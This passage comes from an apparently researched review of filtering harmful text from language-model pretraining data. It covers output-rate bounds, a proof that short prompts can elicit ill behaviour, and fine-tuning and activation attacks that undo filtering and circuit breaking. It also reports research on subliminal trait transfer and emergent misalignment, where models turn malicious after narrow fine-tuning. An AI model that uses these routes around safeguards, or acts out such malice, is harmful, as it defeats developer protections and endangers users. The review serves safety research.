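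Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. When entanglement is high, pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs another. In a toy network with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves similarly, a model that has seen little toxic text will be harder to steer away from toxicity without side effects.

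The larger models provide modest evidence for this explanation. Simple classifiers applied to the models' attention heads recognised toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the model's training data included 25% 4chan text than when it was C4 alone. Accuracy improved more noticeably for the best heads, which are the ones steering uses. Models trained with moderate amounts of 4chan text also scored higher on a general knowledge test, but they had trained on more text overall.

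Li and colleagues tested only one small model design and data from one forum, which is too little to support their claim of a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. Their result does give developers who control how people use a model a reason to keep some toxic text in its training data. But someone who downloads the weights can turn the steering off, leaving a base model that is more toxic than a filtered one. The experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier suggests a compromise, since their models learned to recognise toxic text without being trained to predict it.

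### A capability result from Anthropic

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of medium-sized models on equal numbers of examples, with and without filtering. Filtering lowered accuracy on their four-option weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report a 33% reduction, which is the relative drop in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The relative drop in raw accuracy is 9%.

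Subtracting chance is reasonable, because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If we assume that each model guessed at random whenever it could not answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions and the filtered model 7.7%. The 33% relative cut is imprecise because even the unfiltered model scored only a little above chance. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the relative cut runs from about 22% to 44%.

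The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics. The 33% figure is a fall in capability, not in the rate of harmful output.

### What developers disclose

Longpre and colleagues compiled the published details of 17 well-known language models, from BERT in 2018 to LLaMA. Developers filtered the training data for quality in all 17 models, but for toxicity in only four: T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM. T5's developers used a list of banned words, Chinchilla's used Google's SafeSearch, and LaMDA's used a trained classifier. Developers rarely explained why they chose a filter or how it affected the model.

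Later publications give more detail, though not always about models in use. Beam's developers listed their filters in a 2026 technical report. Chen and colleagues published their classifiers' test scores, the threshold and the effect on the model, but for experimental models.

Maini and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data safety report card" with every pretraining dataset. It would show the distribution of the dataset's safety scores and how often phrases associated with 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. This would make corpora easier to compare if developers used the same classifier and phrases. To let others check how well filtering had worked, a developer would also have to publish the classifier's recall on human-labelled documents and the base model's harmful output rate, with the prompts, sampling settings and judge used to measure that rate.

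## What the bound does not cover

A model that rarely produces harmful text without a prompt may still produce it almost every time when given a prompt chosen to elicit it. Further training can also teach a model what the filter removed from its pretraining data, and a model can learn harmful things from documents that are individually harmless.

### From an average to a single prompt

Let h be the unprompted harmful output rate, π(c) the probability that an unprompted text begins with the opening c, and h(c) the harmful output rate after that opening. If we take all openings of some fixed length, h is at least the sum of π(c)h(c) over them. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed h, and therefore

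h(c) ≤ h / π(c)

In the running example, h is 0.053% if the model matches its filtered corpus. An opening that begins 1% of texts can then lead to harm at most 5.3% of the time, and one that begins 0.1% of texts at most 53% of the time. The formula gives no limit for openings that begin 0.053% of texts or fewer. Similarly, a model with an overall harm rate of one in a million could respond harmfully every time to a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, because this would add only one in a billion to the overall rate. The planted triggers described earlier come close to this worst case.

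Most prompts are too rare for the overall rate to limit how often the model continues them harmfully. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a typical ten-token opening has a probability of about one in 500 million. An overall rate of 0.053% gives no limit for typical openings of four tokens or more, and a rate of one in a million gives none from seven tokens. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% after a typical ten-token opening, the developer would need an overall rate of about 2 in 100 billion, and confirming that would take roughly 150 billion samples with no harmful output. The developer can test a known prompt with far fewer samples by sampling from it directly, since 300 harmless continuations give the same 1% limit, but nobody can list all the prompts that users might try.

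The average still limits how common bad openings are. Openings that lead to harm at least half the time can begin at most 2h of unprompted texts, or 0.11% in the running example. Similarly, if users choose no opening more than 50 times as often as the model would produce it, their average harmful output rate is at most 50h, or about 2.7%. An attacker who always uses the same rare opening chooses it millions of times as often as the model would, so this calculation gives no useful limit on the attacker's rate.

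### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

The conditional limit allows for prompts that reliably lead to harm, but doesn't show that any exist. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such prompts exist and can be short.

In this analysis, every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the unprompted model is treated as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. If the ill-behaved component produces only harmful text and the well-behaved one produces none, α is the unprompted harmful output rate. By Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component, α/(1 − α), by the prompt's probability under that component divided by its probability under the well-behaved one.

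The proof assumes that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number γ. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component adds more than β nats, on average, to the log of the probability ratio, however much text came before it.

With β = 2, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4. In the running example, where α is 0.053%, the weight of the ill-behaved component rises to about 61% after four sentences and 99% after six. The theorem makes this precise. For any ε above zero, some prompt with a length of

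(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The table gives this length for ε = 0.1.

| Weight of the ill-behaved component (α) | Sentences at β = 1 | Sentences at β = 2 | Sentences at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.053% | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| One in a million | 17.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| One in a billion | 24.4 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

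Filtering lengthens the prompt only slightly, because prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. At β = 2, lowering α from 1% to 0.053% adds 1.5 sentences, and lowering it by another factor of a thousand adds about 3.5. Returning the best of n responses doesn't help much either. By the researchers' formula, it adds (ln n)/β sentences, which is less than one for n = 4 and β = 2.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's safety-trained model Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component of a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to show some unwanted behaviour, such as being disagreeable. When they prompted the original model with sentences from this copy, its output approached the copy's after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

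A base model without safety training also became ill-behaved when prompted this way. Its estimated β was about a fifth of the chat model's. The researchers conjecture that safety training may lower α but raise β, making unwanted behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

The bound's assumptions are open to several objections, some of which appear in the paper. The fine-tuned copy may not resemble any real component of the model. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't show that a model will write a long harmful text. It also assumes that every sentence has a single true score, although people often disagree about what is harmful.

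The bound also makes the strong assumption that the ill-behaved component stays bad after every prompt. The harmful documents in a corpus probably don't fit this assumption, since even an abusive forum will contain ordinary posts about football. The assumption that every new sentence adds β nats may fail too, because the two components might converge after a long prompt. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the nats added by each sentence shrink slowly as the prompt grows.

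The theorem guarantees only a prompt made of text that the ill-behaved component would write. A user may therefore have to supply several abusive sentences to get one more from the model, and that extra sentence adds little harm. The theorem is also about what a model tends to write, so it doesn't show that a prompt can bring out a recipe the model never learned.

The theorem requires α to be above zero, so it does not apply to a model that perfectly imitates a perfectly cleaned corpus. Exponential reweighting never brings α to zero, and removal does so only if the classifier catches every harmful document. The documents it misses may also change β. Those that look like ordinary text would lower β, so bringing out the behaviour would take a longer prompt, while those written in a distinctive code would raise it.

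### When the prompt contains the information

A user can also put the missing information into the prompt. Filtering does not remove a base model's general ability to answer questions from a passage, even if its corpus contained nothing on the subject.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers that the benchmark's developers had labelled as relevant to biological threats. For each one, they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Without the abstract, the filtered models answered little better than chance. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may reflect the unfiltered model's background knowledge.

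The experiment idealises a model that searches the web, because the prompt always contained exactly the right passage. The researchers also note that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. The danger is greater if the model can do something with the passage that the person cannot, such as explain it or combine it with other sources, but the experiment did not test this.

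Circuit breaking partly closes the gap. After pretraining, the developer trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activations, which disrupts how the model processes that text. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the questions even when they had the abstract. However, when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on biology papers, every combination of defences failed.

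A developer who keeps the weights private can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when trusted users are using it.

### Fine-tuning a filtered model

The same researchers tested how well filtering works when someone later trains the model on the subject that was filtered out. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" removed everything flagged by the word search described earlier. The "weak filter" did the same to the web text, but removed an annealing document only if the classifier flagged it too.

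They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the researchers removed 405 that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options together and the option it gives the highest probability per unit of length counts as its answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

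The scores below come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group EleutherAI published the unfiltered model. MMLU is a broad test of factual knowledge, and the last column averages it with three tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
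| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 56.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe the best filtered models as close to random chance, which is true only of the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter halved the unfiltered model's margin over chance, from 18 points to 9, which is still a larger relative cut than the one-third cut Anthropic reported for its filtered models. The strong filter did slightly worse than the weak one on multiple choice, but with 868 questions the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance.

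Neither filter did much damage to general ability. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. Filtering probably didn't cause this gain, because LAMBADA seems very sensitive to the details of training. The annealing phase alone had lowered the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by 16 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 biology papers that accompany the benchmark. They went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark's questions were based on these papers, so the training data closely matched the test.

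Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model failed much sooner, after a small amount of the same training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke it, though the same articles taught the filtered models nothing about the benchmark. Circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, whereas filtered models had much less to recover.

The researchers also attacked the models by altering their internal activations. This raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models tricks for choosing among options rather than biology.

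Another experiment supports this suspicion. The researchers had Claude rewrite the biology papers to contain false information and added the false versions to the annealing data, expecting them to make relearning harder. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false papers should not teach correct biology, the researchers suggest that the papers made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

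O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time. The benchmark and its papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to collect. They leave open how much such data an attacker would need, and describe their models as resistant to fine-tuning rather than immune.

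These results are about what a model knows, and may not apply to its tendency to produce abuse. The researchers also tested models from Maini and colleagues' study, whose filters targeted toxic and other harmful text. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could also overcome their safety training.

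### A filtered model that relearned medicine quickly

A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages and, like Rathi and Radford, tried to keep medical knowledge out. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had deleted 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, and counted how many tokens it needed to predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

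The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens, about as much text as a short novel. To make relearning harder, Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. With suppression added, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens.

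The table compares this with token filtering and with RMU, an unlearning method used after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal activations on medical text. The researchers applied RMU to the document-filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
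| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model*

The advantage of suppression over filtering grew from a factor of 3 to 20 as the models got larger. Suppression barely changed the loss on general text. The largest suppressed model did somewhat worse than the filtered one on biology questions, but better than the models with token filtering or RMU. However, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker setting for the largest one, so the trend with size is uncertain. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining.

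Suppression also makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. If the classifier flags a harmless document, an ordinary filter only removes it, but suppression may train the model against it. Harmful documents that the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, and suppression counteracts them only if its effect extends beyond the documents it uses.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times the amount that was enough here. As a share of pretraining tokens, their amount was still more than 100 times as large. The studies measured different things, so the results may both be correct.

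Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how many questions it answers correctly. A model can probably get better at predicting papers by learning their vocabulary, layout and usual phrases, which recur in every paper. But to answer a question about a particular virus, it has to learn a specific fact that may appear in only a few papers.

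Glarou and Jaggi's results show that prediction and question answering can recover at different speeds. They continued training the two largest models well after these matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse than the filtered ones on medical questions.

Their results also show that a high loss is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. In one small model, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimiser's running statistics, which help determine the size and direction of each update. The loss on medical papers rose by 11 nats per token, compared with 0.5 when the statistics were separate. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared after a few steps of fine-tuning, and relearning took about as many tokens as before. A developer who measured only the loss before release would have greatly overestimated this model's safety.

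The attacks were also tuned differently. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer tokens.

The subjects also differed. Medicine is broad and overlaps with much of biology and everyday life, so a model trained on a filtered corpus probably still learns a good deal that helps with medical text. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrower and more technical subject. Their unfiltered model was also harder to match, since it had seen about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Glarou and Jaggi's models.

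Model size alone is less likely to explain the gap, because Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models relearned medicine slightly faster than the smaller ones. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could check how many tokens a filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model's loss on unseen biology papers. That would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

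### Facts that no single document states

All of the bounds start from a score for each document. This misses harm that arises only when a model combines several documents.

Suppose a dangerous process depends on a secret setting between 0 and 999. One document contains a random number in that range, and another contains the number to add to it to get the setting, ignoring any thousands digit in the sum. Each number alone is equally likely to be any value in the range, whatever the setting is, so no classifier that scores one document at a time can detect the secret, even though the two documents together reveal it. Scoring pairs of documents would catch this case, but a corpus of a billion documents has about 500 quadrillion pairs, and scoring pairs would still miss a secret split across three documents.

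Real facts are rarely hidden so perfectly, but models can draw conclusions from scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on five tasks whose data implied some fact without stating it. The fine-tuned models could state the fact and combine it with what they already knew in new tasks, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. In some cases, models fine-tuned on the examples inferred the fact when models given the examples only in their prompt did not. GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve.

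*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses findings that a model trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour, even if no training example does. It also discusses findings that models absorb more from sources that the rest of their training data supports than from sources that it contradicts. What a model learns from one document can therefore depend on others, and a classifier that scores each document separately can't account for this.

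Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated the ability only in fine-tuning, where all the data was about the task. In pretraining, the relevant documents might be a few among billions of unrelated ones, and the model might never connect them. But pretraining corpora are so large that they may also contain many more clues.

This kind of inference is consistent with the earlier bounds on the unprompted rate. If no document in the cleaned corpus states the dangerous fact, a model that matches the corpus exactly will almost never state it without a prompt. The risk comes from a user who asks for it directly. The corpus contains no such question, so it doesn't determine the model's answer, and a capable model may work out the fact. Even if a filter removed every clue, a sufficiently capable model might rediscover the fact from general science, as people once did.

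### Traits passed on through harmless data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as a strong preference for cats, and had it write unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on that text. The student sometimes developed the same preference, even though the text never mentioned cats.

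*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reviews the evidence for subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also demonstrated it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

If a teacher model can pass on a liking for cats through lists of numbers, it might also pass on a tendency to give harmful answers. A harm classifier would not catch this, because a list of numbers contains nothing that could count as harmful under a policy. Lowering the threshold would help only if it removed nearly all lists of numbers. The developer would need to know which model wrote each document and whether that model had unwanted traits.

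Some alternatives to removal, such as the rewritten documents of Maini and colleagues, use text written by a model. Checking each document for harmful content would not rule out that traits of the model that wrote it transfer to a model trained on it. There is no evidence that this happened with those documents.

All of these demonstrations used fine-tuning on student models that had already been through pretraining and instruction training. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a network and leaves its original parameters fixed. Pretraining updates all of a network's parameters, so if the paper is right, subliminal learning may not be a problem in pretraining. The explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

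### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven, since a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. They tried to avoid this misbehaviour by changing the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task, but found no schedule that clearly improved the model's behaviour on other questions while fitting the training data equally well.

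They also found that the internal activations of either the base model or the original instruction-trained model on a question helped predict how badly the model would answer it after narrow fine-tuning. Which questions the model answers badly may therefore depend partly on pretraining. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions for questions like those in the training data and for unrelated ones, which may be why the behaviour spreads.

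A document score fails here for a less fundamental reason than in the earlier examples. A classifier could learn to recognise insecure code, but a developer who wants to reduce threats and hate speech would have no reason to look for it. The code isn't in H, so the residual harm rate doesn't include it, even if training on it makes the model more likely to write threats. To catch such cases, the developer would have to know in advance which harmless-looking data affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

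Emergent misalignment is also a finding about fine-tuning. Web corpora contain a lot of insecure code, but also vast amounts of ordinary text on other subjects. A base model that became malicious on those subjects would predict the ordinary text less well, so pretraining would correct it. Narrow fine-tuning lacks this correction because its data does not cover the other subjects. The effect is therefore probably weaker in pretraining, though this argument is less reassuring for prompts that are rare in the corpus. A developer who fine-tunes a filtered model on a narrow task should measure its harmful output rate again, including on subjects unrelated to the task.
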